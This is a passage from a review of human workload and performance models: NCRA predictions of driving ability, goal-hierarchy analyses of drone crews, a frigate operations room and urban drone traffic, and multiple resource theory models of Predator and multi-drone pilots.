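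*Sensory-motor and cognitive tests predict driving ability of persons with brain disorders* (Innes, Jones and colleagues, 2007) covered 50 patients, most of whom had had a stroke. *Prediction of Driving Ability in People With Dementia- and Non-Dementia-Related Brain Disorders* (Innes, Jones and colleagues, 2009) covered 200, and a later New Zealand comparison of six methods covered 501. The table gives the percentage of people each method classified correctly.

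| People | NCRA, fitted | NCRA, cross-validated | Logistic regression, fitted | Logistic regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| 200 | 70% | not reported | 70% | not reported |
| 501 | 66% or 74% | not possible | 77% or 78% | 75–76% |

(The last row has two figures in places because two published accounts of the 501-person comparison differ. Both state that cross-validating NCRA was not possible.)

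NCRA never beats regression in this table, and regression did better by ten percentage points in the one cross-validated comparison. Simply predicting that all 200 patients would fail the road test would have been right 56% of the time.

The fitted figures are generally a poor guide to accuracy on new people. The 501-person comparison included a support vector machine, a much more flexible method, which correctly classified more than 99% of the people it was fitted to. Under cross-validation, its accuracy fell to 73 to 76%, no better than plain regression.

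The overall percentages for the 200 patients hide a large difference in the kinds of mistake:

| Among 200 patients | NCRA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified, of the 112 who failed | 46% (about 52) | 74% (about 83) |
| Correctly identified, of the 88 who passed | 99% (about 87) | 64% (about 56) |

NCRA missed more than half of the people who failed, but it hardly ever predicted failure for someone who passed. The second result is probably mostly an effect of the method. The people who pass set the boundary, so almost none of them in the fitted group can fall below it. If the result were not due to the method, it would be valuable, because a clinic could spare the patients NCRA flagged a dangerous drive.

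NCRA's fitted accuracy may also have dropped so far after the first 50 patients because its estimated requirements can only become more lenient as the group grows. When a patient with unusually slow reactions passes, the estimated requirement for reaction speed goes down, and no later patient can raise it. The method then flags a smaller share of the people who fail. A regression line doesn't drift like this, because each new person pulls it up or down a little.

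A single bad measurement can have the same effect as a genuinely unusual patient. If someone sneezes during the braking test, scores badly and then drives well, the required braking score falls for everybody. Innes and colleagues argue that NCRA handles outliers better than regression because it looks for the particular impairment that limits each person. That is fair for a patient with one severe impairment and good scores elsewhere, whom a regression might pass. But outliers also determine where NCRA sets the boundary, and in that respect it is more sensitive to them than regression is.

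Innes and colleagues got better results when they split the 200 patients into those with diagnosed or suspected dementia and those with other disorders. NCRA then classified 77% of the first group and 80% of the second correctly, against 76% and 75% for regression. NCRA also used more of the tests, which they count in its favour. But they don't report cross-validation for either group, and smaller groups and extra tests would both raise a boundary method's fitted accuracy even if they didn't improve its predictions for new patients. Smaller groups leave the boundaries higher, and an extra test can catch more of the people who fail without misclassifying anyone who passes.

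Hoggarth, Innes and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of a linear and a non-linear model*, tried both methods on 60 healthy drivers aged 70 or over, 16 of whom failed an on-road driving test. At the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of mistake, NCRA identified 75% of those who failed and 95.5% of those who passed, while regression identified 68.8% and 75.0%. Across all possible cut-offs, the difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant. Cross-validation lowered the figures for both methods, especially NCRA's figure for drivers who passed. Hoggarth and colleagues concluded that neither method was accurate enough to rely on alone. In Hoggarth's thesis, the regression's cross-validated accuracy was 60%, whereas assuming that everybody passes would be 73% accurate.

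A rough calculation shows how much of this pattern could arise from chance. Suppose the 60 drivers had random scores on ten tests unrelated to driving or to one another. On any given test, each of the 16 drivers who failed would have a 1 in 45 chance of scoring below all 44 who passed. Over ten tests, NCRA would correctly fail about three of the 16 in the fitted group and wrongly fail no one. About nine of the 44 who passed would have the lowest score among them on at least one test, and NCRA would wrongly fail each of these drivers when cross-validation left them out. A drop in the share of passing drivers classified correctly should therefore be expected even if the real tests were useful.

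There is also some doubt about whether the assessors' verdict is a good measure of safety. Hoggarth followed 56 of the healthy drivers for two years, and those who had failed the road test did not have more crashes or traffic offences than those who had passed, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up.

### Does the limiting resource cause the failure?

The C in NCRA stands for "causal". In *An Elemental Resource for the Human-Task Interface*, Kondraske (1995) says that the resource principles give a cause-and-effect description of how people meet the demands of tasks. This is a stronger claim than people usually draw from regression, and it is the reason to want such a model, because a designer who knows that memory limits performance knows what to fix.

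Under NCRA, each capacity is necessary, so nobody can reach a given level of performance without the required amount, and the capacities are together sufficient, so anyone who has enough of all of them will succeed. *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2026) presents a similar method that also draws a line along the edge of the data but addresses only necessity. NCRA needs both conditions because it predicts that people will perform as well as their scarcest capacity allows.

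The driving results count against sufficiency. According to NCRA, about 60 of the 112 patients who failed on the road had enough of everything measured. Innes and colleagues suggest that the tests may have missed something driving requires, such as insight, confidence, a suitable attitude or knowledge of the road code. The models may also have been unsuitable, or the assessors may have made mistakes.

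If the first explanation is right, it is a serious problem for diagnosis, because NCRA can't identify a capacity that nobody measured. When it predicts a score instead of a pass or a fail, it always treats the measured capacity with the lowest predicted score as the limit. Suppose the new drone operator in the example is held back by not trusting the drones' software. NCRA will still identify memory as the limit, and the designer will build a better memory aid.

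Necessity is harder to test, because a boundary depends on very few people. In the drone example, the requirement for finding eight boats comes only from operators E and F. Without F, the required decision speed rises from 6 to 9 a minute. Memory and decision speed then tie as the new operator's limiting resource, and the advice changes because the memory display no longer raises the prediction.

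Larger groups help by putting more people near the edge, but even a group of hundreds may have few there. In the online manual for Dul's method, *Chapter 4 Data analysis* similarly notes that if few cases lie near the relevant corners of the graph, the empty space between them may be due to chance. The method's software includes a statistical test for this. A similar test would be useful in NCRA, though it could only rule out chance. An empty corner can also appear because two abilities tend to go together. If people with good memories also happen to decide quickly, memory will look necessary for a job that needs only quick decisions.

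The direct way to establish that a capacity limits performance is to change that capacity. If memory limits an operator, a memory aid should improve that operator's performance, and an equally good aid for another capacity should not. Kondraske and colleagues proposed in 1997 that therapists should treat the limiting resources of patients who have trouble walking, which would have provided such a test. But the mobility, surgery and driving studies measured people without changing their capacities. They show that NCRA can sometimes predict performance, and fairly well for the medical students, but not that the capacity it identifies is the one that limits a person.

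### Operators of automated systems

No published study appears to have applied NCRA to people who supervise automated systems. Kondraske presented the theory at a defence engineering conference in 2011, using pilots and soldiers as examples, but gave no data from either. The nearest case is a use of the broader theory, mentioned by Dillon and colleagues, to measure the performance of telerobotic systems (robots that a person operates from a distance). But measuring how well a robot and its operator perform is different from predicting which of the operator's abilities will run out first.

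The method would be useful for choosing and training operators. Two people who do equally badly with the same drones may need different help, and a workload model with one standard operator can't show that. Johnson and colleagues suggested that their results could affect how hospitals select surgeons. Selection would need far better evidence than exists now, because a boundary set by a handful of people could exclude a candidate who would do the job well.

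NCRA is less suited to the question the Army faced with the LHX. An analyst needs a good number of people who have already done the job to draw its curves, so the equipment, or at least a realistic simulator, has to exist. The LHX analysts needed neither experienced operators nor working equipment. If a software update changes what the operator has to do, the old curves may no longer apply, and someone has to collect the data again.

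NCRA also treats the job as a single task with a fixed demand. In the coastline search, the operator struggled because two videos and a rerouting decision arrived together. NCRA would reflect that only in the final score, and wouldn't show when the trouble arose or whether moving one task would have solved it. It also doesn't allow for capacities that compete. An operator may do well on separate tests of memory and scanning but be unable to do both at once. The minimum rule assumes a box-shaped envelope, but Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation and that a real envelope may be curved, which would allow for some of these trade-offs.

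An analyst could try to combine the two approaches by keeping the moment-by-moment demands of the workload model and replacing its single threshold with each operator's measured capacities. But demand and capacity would have to be in the same units, and the Black Hawk scales are for rating tasks and include no test of how much a particular pilot can supply.

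## Drones directed from an aircraft and drone traffic over a city: breaking the work down by goals

The LHX analysts could plan for a helicopter that didn't exist yet because they knew roughly what its pilot would have to do. The designer of a drone system may not know the operator's tasks even roughly, because they depend on who or what performs them. An operator might steer a drone around a storm or check a route that software has proposed, but the goal of keeping the drone clear of the storm is the same. Two research groups, one Canadian and one Swedish, have therefore built their hierarchies out of goals instead of tasks.

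### Each goal as a feedback loop

The Canadian method is hierarchical goal analysis, which Keith Hendy and colleagues proposed in 2002. Chow, Crebolder and colleagues (2007) explain its steps in *Application of hierarchical goal analysis to the Halifax Class frigate operations room*. The method is based on William Powers's perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to reduce the difference between what they perceive and what they want to perceive. An operator who wants a drone at least 10 km from a storm sees that the drone is 6 km away, changes the route and looks again. If the wind then pushes the storm closer, the operator does something different to reach the same goal. *Operational Analysis and Performance Modeling* (Hou and Kobierski, 2006) gives this ability to cope with outside disturbances as the main reason for applying the theory to drones.

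Each goal in the hierarchy completes the sentence "I want to perceive that…" and has one controlled variable, which the operator monitors and adjusts to reach the goal. Analysts finish the hierarchy before assigning each goal, at every level, to one operator, which may be a person or a piece of software. If the crew or the software changes, they can reassign the goals without rebuilding the hierarchy.

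Here is an invented example for the operator of the two search drones:

| "I want to perceive that…" | Controlled variable | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| both drones are clear of the storm | distance to the storm | Operator | Operator |
| – the storm's position is up to date | age of the weather report | Operator | Software |
| – each drone has a safe route | planned route | Operator | Software |
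| – each drone is on its route | distance off route | Operator | Software |

The software cuts the operator's goals from four to one. But the operator is still responsible for the top goal, so the software has to report on the three goals below it, and the operator has to absorb those reports. Upward flow analysis finds such reporting links. Stability analysis looks for a variable that different operators control for different goals. For example, if the software plans a route and the operator changes it to keep a boat in the camera's view, they may keep undoing each other's changes.

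### A drone crew aboard a patrol aircraft

Canada's defence research agency first used the method in a three-year project on controlling several drones from a maritime patrol aircraft. The project tested software agents that would adapt the crew's displays and controls to changes in the mission and the operators' state. According to Chow and colleagues, the analysts assigned the goals twice, once among three human crew members and once among the same three plus an intelligent agent.

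To turn goals into a simulation, analysts must also specify what starts and ends each goal and what it demands of the operator. Lamoureux, Bos and colleagues (2004) did this for the pilots of a naval helicopter in *Modelling the Sea King Helicopter in the Integrated Performance Modelling Environment (IPME)*. In their model, goals are triggered by events such as a radio call rather than by a fixed timeline, and a top-level goal called "Determine what goal to pursue" determines which one the pilot works on. If the pilot is using the sonar and feels an unusual vibration, the model starts the emergency procedure and puts the sonar work in a queue. This is more realistic than the LHX model, in which the analysts arranged the tasks in advance. However, the demands are ratings on the same four components as in the LHX study, and some of the other inputs were educated guesses.

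The drone simulation compared the crew's work with and without agents by measuring how often tasks conflicted, how many were in progress at once, and how long they took (Hou and Kobierski, 2005, *Performance modeling of agent-aided operator-interface interaction for the control of multiple UAVs*). It predicted that with agents the operators could keep working under high time pressure and would finish critical tasks sooner.

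The researchers then built a prototype with six groups of agent functions and compared human operators' performance with and without it at three levels of workload. Hou and Kobierski (2006), in *Intelligent Adaptive Interfaces*, report that the agents significantly reduced workload and improved situation awareness (the operators' grasp of what was going on), and that these results confirmed the simulation.

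The experiment is stronger evidence that the agents help than that the model is accurate. Real operators had to handle any extra work the agents created, and they still did better with them. But the model would probably have predicted a benefit anyway, unless it included the work of supervising the agents. The drone analysis stopped once the goals had been assigned, without the upward flow analysis that would have listed the new reports. A harder test of the model would be to predict which agents help most, or how many seconds each one saves.

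### Two officers, one heading

Chow and colleagues carried out the missing steps on a Canadian frigate, where the crew tracks and fights other vessels from the operations room. The goal "use of the sea is denied to enemy forces" splits into seven subgoals, one of which is good situation awareness. That requires an accurate picture of the surrounding traffic, which is the operations room officer's goal. The officer in charge of above-water warfare is responsible for the part of that picture covering ships on the surface. Further down the hierarchy, a track supervisor keeps each ship's recorded position up to date. The full hierarchy has 563 goals and up to nine levels.

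More than one person controlled 17 of the 93 external variables in the hierarchy, including the ship's heading and speed. The officer fighting submarines may want one course while the officer fighting surface ships and aircraft wants another. Both may have plenty of time and attention to give the order, so a model that compares each person's demands with their capacity would not detect the conflict. One proposed remedy was to send every such order through the operations room officer when there are threats above and below the water at the same time.

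The upward flow analysis found 878 cases where one person needed feedback on a goal that someone else was handling (the report's summary gives 776). It also showed that the seating was poorly matched to the flow of feedback. The two warfare officers sat side by side, although only one item of feedback passed between them. The anti-submarine officer shared 78 items with the operations room officer, but the other warfare officer sat between them.

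### Six levels of drone traffic

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) examines a job that doesn't exist yet, managing delivery drones, air taxis and ambulance helicopters over a Swedish city. Air traffic controllers can manually direct only about 7 to 15 ordinary aircraft at a time, and drones over a city would be closer together and cross the screen faster. A central automated system, which the air traffic controllers advising the researchers called "The Computer in Brussels", would therefore have to coordinate most of the traffic.

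The study uses the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and automation share control. It sorts everything the controller perceives, decides or does into six levels:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | Two delivery companies are in each other's way |
| 5. Effects | What should the outcome be? | No conflicts above the delivery hubs |
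| 4. Values | How much is acceptable, and what gives way? | Are there enough conflicts to justify stepping in? |
| 3. Generic plans | Which standard plan would work? | Close the air above each hub to other companies |
| 2. Implementation | How does the plan fit this case? | Draw the boundary and set the altitudes |
| 1. Physical | What moves where? | One drone steers around another |

The analyst then draws a chart called a Score, with time running from left to right and the levels stacked from bottom to top. The analyst marks each perception, decision and action with a coloured dot at its time and level.

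### Two delivery hubs in 3 minutes 23 seconds

In one scenario, two companies fly parcels from neighbouring hubs and their routes cross. Lundberg and colleagues ran it in a traffic simulator and timed the controller's steps:

| Time | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| 0:13–0:47 | Adds both services, sees that their routes cross and that they use the same altitudes, and suspects a conflict |
| 0:51–1:33 | Simulates the traffic, fast-forwards and inspects the predicted conflicts |
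| 1:33 | Decides that the problem is crossing traffic above the hubs, that there should be none, and that there is enough of it to justify stepping in |
| 1:47–2:08 | Puts a geofence (a virtual boundary) around each hub to keep out the other company's drones, and checks the effect |
| 2:13–2:14 | Makes the same three kinds of decision about the conflicts that remain between the hubs |
| 2:40–3:06 | Moves one service to different altitudes and checks again |
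| 3:23 | Decides that the conflicts are resolved |

All ten decisions in the full record are on the top three levels, while the 21 perceptions and actions are on levels 2 and 3. An ordinary task list would include drawing the geofence and changing the altitudes, but it could easily miss the judgements that made those actions right. The simulator doesn't help with those judgements, since it displays routes, drones and conflicts but no information at levels 4 to 6.

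Controllers do nothing on level 1, because the researchers decided against having them steer individual drones. Steering a drone, like flying by hand, would leave controllers no time to plan or to reconsider the situation.

In the original scenario, the drones were already in the air and dodging one another. In the timed version, the controller sorts out the conflict before either company starts flying, when a delay of three and a half minutes is acceptable. With more companies, planning might take too long. Ten companies make 45 pairs, and if every pair needed 3 minutes 23 seconds, the planning would take about two and a half hours. The total would probably be lower, since one geofence can keep out several rivals at once. The time per pair also comes from a single recorded run.

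### Where the controller and the software collide

The Score for the two hubs leaves out the automation's internal decisions, so it can't directly show clashes between the controller and the software. Lundberg and colleagues find these clashes by working out what the controller and the software can each decide at each level.

The best example is an ambulance helicopter that is approaching the hospital at low altitude but may land somewhere else. Five people with air traffic control experience discussed how to handle it. The options included a geofence that moves with the helicopter and a dedicated tube of airspace. If the central system lets drones fly freely and doesn't support tubes, a controller who sees the need for one has reframed the situation at level 6, but the software offers no plan at level 3 to carry the idea out. More time wouldn't help, because the designers excluded that option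 years earlier.

The scheme in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, which draws on the same framework, is meant to make such encounters less surprising. Designers choose in advance the level at which the automation presents information to the operator. That level stays constant so that the operator knows what to expect, and only the timing adapts to events.

### Time to act, but no basis for choosing

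The group discussing the helicopter also noticed that nobody had set a principle for deciding which aircraft gets priority. Suppose an ambulance helicopter and a police drone need the same airspace in five minutes, and the controller can move either one in ten seconds. Both the queueing calculation and the LHX method would predict success, because utilisation is low and no resource is near its limit, but the controller has no basis for choosing which aircraft to move. The gap is easy to see on the six levels, because the actions at levels 2 and 3 have no value at level 4 to guide them.

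The display can cause the same problem. The Swedish simulator marks conflicts in the air with bright crosses but shows nothing about noise or crowds on the ground. A controller with a free minute will naturally look for more conflicts, even if the real danger is a drone above a packed square. Lundberg and colleagues point out that making a system more efficient within one frame can make it harder for people to question that frame.

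Goal analysis and task analysis differ less than their names suggest. Hierarchical task analysis also starts from goals, and Annett's basic unit includes feedback. Chow and colleagues see the main difference as the order of work. Task analysts usually begin with a known operator's responsibilities, whereas goal analysts assign people last. *Perceptual control and feedback control in the analysis of complex tasks* combines the two by building perceptual control theory into hierarchical task analysis.

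### Few numbers, and several ways to divide the work

A goal hierarchy doesn't measure how hard the work is. On the frigate, the aircraft controller had 16 goals and the above-water warfare officer had 111, but Chow and colleagues warn against reading these counts as workload, because controlling an aircraft can take a lot of attention. To predict overload, the analyst still needs times, ratings and a threshold, which have the same problems here as in the Army's models. The six levels don't provide them either. Nobody has tested the Swedish design in real traffic.

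The hierarchy also depends on who draws it. The Sea King analysts disagreed about whether "Fly the aircraft" belongs above or below conducting the mission, so they let any goal take priority over any other when the situation requires it. That is sensible for a pilot, but it means the hierarchy no longer ranks the goals in a fixed order. The frigate team kept revising its goals throughout the 750-person-hour project, and added a new one near the top after 14 of the ship's crew had reviewed the first version. Both the analysts and the crew found the method hard to learn because they were used to thinking in tasks.

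Even the Swedish record, which is timed to the second, depends on the analyst's judgement. It lists starting the simulation of a service as an action but starting the fast-forward as a perception, presumably because the controller does it to look. Another analyst could reasonably have called both actions. Neither the frigate study nor the Swedish one reports an independent analysis of the same work by a second team, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of a goal hierarchy comes from the job and how much from the analyst.

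## The Predator drone: predicting workload when tasks compete

A goal hierarchy can show that a drone pilot must answer a message while keeping the aircraft on course, but not how much the two tasks interfere with each other. The Army's helicopter models, which totaled each kind of demand separately, couldn't show this either. Multiple resource theory, which the American psychologist Christopher Wickens developed around 1980, tries to predict how much any two tasks will interfere. By 2011, Wickens and several colleagues had used it to model the crew of the MQ-1 Predator.

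### Four ways for tasks to compete

As Wickens explains in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), the theory grew out of more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. Wickens looked for what distinguished the pairs that people combined easily from the pairs they didn't, and found three distinctions. A fourth, between two kinds of vision, came later. Two tasks interfere more when they need the same resource in any row of this table:

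| Distinction | One resource | The other | An easy combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of processing | Perceiving and thinking | Choosing and making a response | Steering while noticing other traffic |
| Sensory channel | Sight | Hearing | Watching a map while listening to instructions |
| Type of code | Spatial | Verbal | Drawing a map while explaining the route |
| Visual channel | Focal (text, fine detail) | Ambient (movement, orientation) | Staying in lane while glancing at a display |

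Combining two tasks can still take effort when they use different resources in one row. Someone who reads one message while listening to another uses both eyes and ears, but both tasks involve perception and words.

### Demand plus conflict

In *A Cognitive Model of the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues (2011) use the theory to compute a score by adding two terms. The first is the total demand of the two tasks. The analyst rates each task's demand on five resources (visual, auditory, cognitive, speech and motor) from 0 to 3 and adds up the ratings. The second is conflict, taken from a matrix that rates how badly each pair of resources clashes, from 0 (no clash) to 1 (the worst possible). For example, listening while moving the hands scores 0.4, and listening while talking scores 0.8.

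Their example is a pilot who types in a chat window while flying. Chat rates 1 for visual demand, 1 for cognitive and 2 for motor. Flying rates 2 for visual and 1 for motor. The total demand is therefore 4 + 3 = 7. The part of the matrix that applies to this pair is small:

| | Chat: visual | Chat: cognitive | Chat: motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying: visual | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flying: motor | – | – | 0.6 |

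The visual clash is 1.0 because the pilot has to look at two separate displays, and would be 0.8 if the displays were close together. The motor clash is 0.6 if one hand holds the joystick while the other types, and would be 1.0 if a single hand had to do both in different places. The four cells add up to 2.8.

Total demand can reach 30 for two tasks, but conflict can't exceed 10.6, the sum of all the values in the matrix. Wickens and colleagues therefore multiply conflict by 30/10.6, or 2.83, to give the two terms equal weight. The predicted interference is 7 + (2.83 × 2.8) = 14.9.

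A designer can use the same arithmetic to compare displays. Suppose the message came by radio instead and the pilot answered aloud, with ratings of 1 for auditory demand, 1 for cognitive demand and 2 for speech.

| How the pilot gets the message | Total demand | Conflict | Predicted interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on a separate screen | 7 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| Chat next to the flight display | 7 | 2.6 | 14.4 |
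| Radio | 7 | 1.7 | 11.8 |

Adding up demand alone would show no difference between the three designs, so the theory's contribution is the conflict term. That term is fairly crude because a cell counts in full whenever both tasks use the resources at all, so a brief glance conflicts with flying as much as reading a page of text does.

The matrix also lists each pair of resources only once, which leaves two cells in the example blank and omits the clash between moving the joystick and reading the chat from the sum. Filling in every blank and rescaling to match gives 14.1 for chat on a separate screen and 13.2 for radio. Radio still comes out ahead, but filling in the matrix this way shrinks its advantage from 3.1 points to 0.9, even though nothing about the pilots has changed.

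### The crew of a Predator

The Predator's pilot flies, navigates and fires weapons, while a sensor operator tracks targets and guides missiles with a laser. Each watches more than five displays. Wickens and colleagues modelled a whole mission, from taking control of the aircraft to giving it up. They divided the pilot's work into 18 larger units, such as "pilot maneuvers aircraft into proper position for strike", and the sensor operator's into 16. The pilot's units consist mostly of the same five tasks: flying, navigating, chatting by text, talking, and monitoring the aircraft's systems.

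The analysts took the overall workload of each unit from official manuals and experienced crew members. They divided it among the five resources using the crew members' estimates of the share of time they spent on each display. This assumes that the time spent looking at a display reflects how demanding it is, which won't always be true.

In each unit, the analysts named one task as primary and treated the rest as secondary. The model computes interference only between the primary task and one secondary task at a time, and weights each result by how long the pilot spends on that secondary task.

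The same ranking determines what happens when the pilot can't do everything. Interference mostly affects the secondary tasks, and if the demands are too high, or a clash in the matrix reaches 1.0, the pilot drops a task. Under this rule, the pilot in the example can't chat and fly at the same time, because the clash between the two displays is 1.0. If flying is the primary task, chat has to wait. But when the pilot has found a target and is getting orders to strike it, the model makes navigating primary and flying secondary. Wickens and colleagues point out that a complete model would also have to predict which task the pilot drops and for how long. Naming one primary task isn't enough to predict this when several secondary tasks are competing.

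Because pilots drop tasks, the model produces two workload curves. Prescriptive workload is the workload the pilot would experience by doing everything the mission plan requires at once. Descriptive workload is the much lower workload that remains after the pilot drops something. Low descriptive workload therefore doesn't prove that the mission is going well, because the pilot may be ignoring the radio.

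The pilot's workload peaks while moving the aircraft into position for a strike. During this time, the pilot looks back and forth between two displays, dividing attention almost equally, and is also talking or listening about 90% of the time. Wickens and colleagues suggest limiting the conversations the pilot has to follow after the decision to fire. The sensor operator's workload peaks while steering the missile with a joystick. The operator isn't talking to anyone at that point, so the advice is to avoid adding any tasks, especially communication tasks. An analyst can also automate a task in the model and rerun the mission.

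These suggestions are sensible, though an experienced crew might have made them without a model. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had not checked the predictions against performance in a Predator simulator.

### One pilot, up to four aircraft

The Predator model ran in IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, which the US Army Research Laboratory developed. IMPRINT is a discrete-event simulation built around a network of tasks. The analyst specifies how long each task takes, what can follow it and what it demands of the operator. The program then steps through the mission and records the operator's workload whenever a task starts or ends. It draws times and branches at random where the analyst has specified a range.

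In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) used IMPRINT at the Air Force Institute of Technology to find out whether one pilot could fly several Predators at once. Demand for Predator patrols was growing faster than the supply of pilots. The aircraft would share only the pilot, and each would keep its own sensor operator and intelligence coordinator.

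Their model has a separate set of tasks for each aircraft, plus messages that arrive at random. Three quarters of the messages are text chat and the rest are voice. A message may prompt a reply, which may prompt another. Messages come more often when the mission gets busy, such as when the aircraft stops circling a building and starts following a car that has left it. McGrogan and Schneider call this dynamic surveillance, in contrast to benign surveillance. Ten experienced Predator pilots in North Dakota checked the task times, difficulty ratings and message frequency.

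The conflict term has a large effect in this model. Repositioning the aircraft during dynamic surveillance gives a workload of 18.3. If a chat message arrives at the same time, it rises to 39.3. With three messages at once, it reaches 105.8, and the conflict term accounts for 72.2 of that.

McGrogan and Schneider needed an overload threshold to interpret such numbers. The pilots had told them that dynamic surveillance with a single aircraft took all their attention and that they had to pass some of the communication to other crew members. In a 12-hour simulation of this task, workload stayed below 58.3 90% of the time. McGrogan and Schneider rounded this figure to 60 and used it as the threshold, noting that earlier IMPRINT models of people at workstations had used the same value.

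This method has one advantage over the LHX threshold, which came from the top of the rating scale. If an analyst doubled every workload value in the model, the threshold would double too, and the predictions would stay the same. But nobody observed a pilot making mistakes at a workload of 60. The pilots said that a certain kind of mission was hard, and the researchers chose the 90th percentile themselves. The 80th percentile would fit the pilots' comments just as well and would make every fleet look more overloaded.

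The model then predicted how much of a shift the pilot would spend above the threshold, with and without half an hour of dynamic surveillance by one of the aircraft:

| Aircraft | Benign only: time above 60 | Benign only: peak | With dynamic event: time above 60 | With dynamic event: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33 | 2.6% | 107 |
| 2 | 0% | 60 | 5.9% | 179 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 188 | 18.0% | 234 |
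| 4 | 21.5% | 385 | 29.3% | 351 |

The 2.6% for one aircraft is close to what the definition of the threshold implies, since a tenth of half an hour is 2% of a two-and-a-half-hour shift, so the other rows are more informative. McGrogan and Schneider concluded that a pilot might manage three aircraft if nothing unusual happened, but only two if one of them might suddenly become busy. The pilots said most dynamic events come without warning, so two is the more realistic limit. The lower peak for four aircraft with a dynamic event is due to chance, because the peak depends on how many tasks happen to coincide.

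The percentages for large fleets also understate the workload, because each shift includes quiet periods when pilots brief one another and hand over the aircraft one by one. In another simulated shift with four aircraft, these periods took up 40% of the time. When McGrogan and Schneider excluded them, the pilot was above the threshold for 36% of the remaining time.

The peaks, however, are higher than any workload a person would experience. The simulated pilot never puts off a task, so it reads three chat messages at once if they arrive together, while a real pilot would read them one after another. The model therefore predicts what Wickens calls prescriptive workload. Removing all communication from one four-aircraft run lowered the peak by 622 points but the average by only 23, so the highest peaks come mostly from messages, many of which could wait.

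The model also underestimates workload, because it counts a pilot with no current task as having none, although the pilot would be checking displays and planning ahead. More aircraft require more of this work and leave less time for it. McGrogan and Schneider could not estimate how much time it takes, so even the limit of two aircraft may be too high. They had compared the model only with pilots' descriptions of flying one aircraft, so the results for more than one were extrapolations.

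Wickens warned in 2008 that multiple resource models can predict relative differences between conditions but not whether a given level of performance is acceptable. On that view, the sharp rise in overload between two and four aircraft is more credible than the exact point at which the pilot can no longer cope.

A threshold set from operators' opinions may also fail to account for conflict between tasks. *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, by Derrick and Wickens, describes experiments in which people did a task together with either an identical task or a different one. They performed reliably better with the different one, but their ratings of difficulty didn't distinguish the two. If pilots are equally unaware of conflict, asking them when they feel saturated may not reveal when their performance suffers.

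### A fighter pilot with drones

An Air Force pilot may one day command several drones while flying a fighter. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, simulated this in IMPRINT and predicted that a pilot could command up to three drones against four enemy aircraft with an acceptable workload. Workload again peaked during heavy communication, and Andrews warned that messages might be delayed or degraded in combat.

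The limit of two Predators is compatible with Andrews's result of three drones and a fighter because Andrews's drones are largely autonomous. The pilot can set a drone's direction, tell it which enemy to engage, or leave more of the tactics to its software. The Predator pilot has to reposition each aircraft and, in a dynamic event, fly it with a stick and throttle. Both results depend on a modeller's judgement of how much workload is acceptable, and Andrews's also depends on the software doing what the pilot expects.

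### Tests with people

Experiments with human pilots can compare multiple resource theory with two simpler theories. Under strict single-channel theory, people do only one task at a time, so doing two tasks together takes as long as doing them one after the other. Under single-resource theory, all tasks draw on one general supply of effort, so interference depends only on how demanding the tasks are. Only multiple resource theory predicts that presenting information by sound instead of visually will help even if the task stays equally demanding.

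In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) asked 18 student pilots to fly a simulated Army drone. They had to fly to known targets and answer questions about them, look for camouflaged bunkers along the way, and watch four gauges for system failures. Each pilot flew one mission with all information shown on the screen and manual control, one with spoken instructions and audible alarms, and one with an autopilot.

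In ordinary flight, the alarms helped pilots notice failures more often and deal with them faster, as multiple resource theory predicts. The alarms made no significant difference while pilots were zooming in to inspect a target. Inspecting a bunker and dealing with a failure at the same time took at least as long as doing them separately, as single-channel theory predicts. Apparently the inspection required so much thought that being free to listen didn't help. The autopilot helped by removing a task. With it, pilots spotted 90% of the bunkers that came into view, compared with 66% when they flew by hand.

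However, the alarm did more than let pilots hear about a failure instead of seeing it. The system also detected the failure for them, whereas without the alarm they had to notice a bar drifting slowly into a red zone. A flashing light might have helped nearly as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

A second experiment added another drone on a separate workstation. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested 36 student pilots (24, according to the abstract) and offered cash prizes for good performance. Adding the second drone lowered the share of bunkers that pilots detected by about 10 to 20 percentage points. With audible alarms, pilots noticed failures in less than half the time they needed without them, and adding the second drone did not significantly slow them.

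This time the alarms also worked during target inspections. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the pilots in the first experiment had chosen to ignore everything else during inspections, and that the pilots in the second didn't because they could win prizes. If so, a model that includes only demand and conflict can't predict when pilots will miss an alarm, because that also depends on how hard they are trying. But the two experiments used different pilots, and too few failures occurred during inspections for a proper statistical test.

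The researchers also tested single-resource theory by adding up the tasks' estimated demands and comparing the totals with performance in the six conditions (three types of support, each with one or two drones).

| Measure | Correlation with total demand |
|---|---|
| How often pilots asked to see or hear instructions again | 0.96 |
| Share of bunkers detected | 0.93 |
| Share of failures detected | 0.49 |
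| Time to detect a failure | 0.18 |

Simple addition did very well on the first two measures, though there were only six conditions. It did badly on failures, where the difference between seeing and hearing mattered most. This is the pattern to expect if demand explains much of the interference and separate resources explain some of the rest.

Strict single-channel theory did worse. If pilots finished one task before starting the next, then the next task would wait one second longer for every second earlier it arrived. The data showed no such relationship. But pilots often took longer to do two tasks together than the total time for doing them separately, probably because they lost time switching between workstations. Wickens and colleagues concluded that a good model would need elements of all three theories.

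In 1995, Sarno and Wickens compared three main workload models, including the method of adding up component ratings that grew out of the LHX study. Sixteen people flew a simple simulator while monitoring instruments and making decisions. The decisions came in 16 versions, which were spoken or written, spatial or verbal, easy or hard, and answered by hand or by voice. Sarno and Wickens then checked each model's predictions against how much each version disturbed the flying. According to Wickens and Dixon, pure single-channel models fitted poorly, and it was important to assume multiple resources but less important to rate how demanding each task was.

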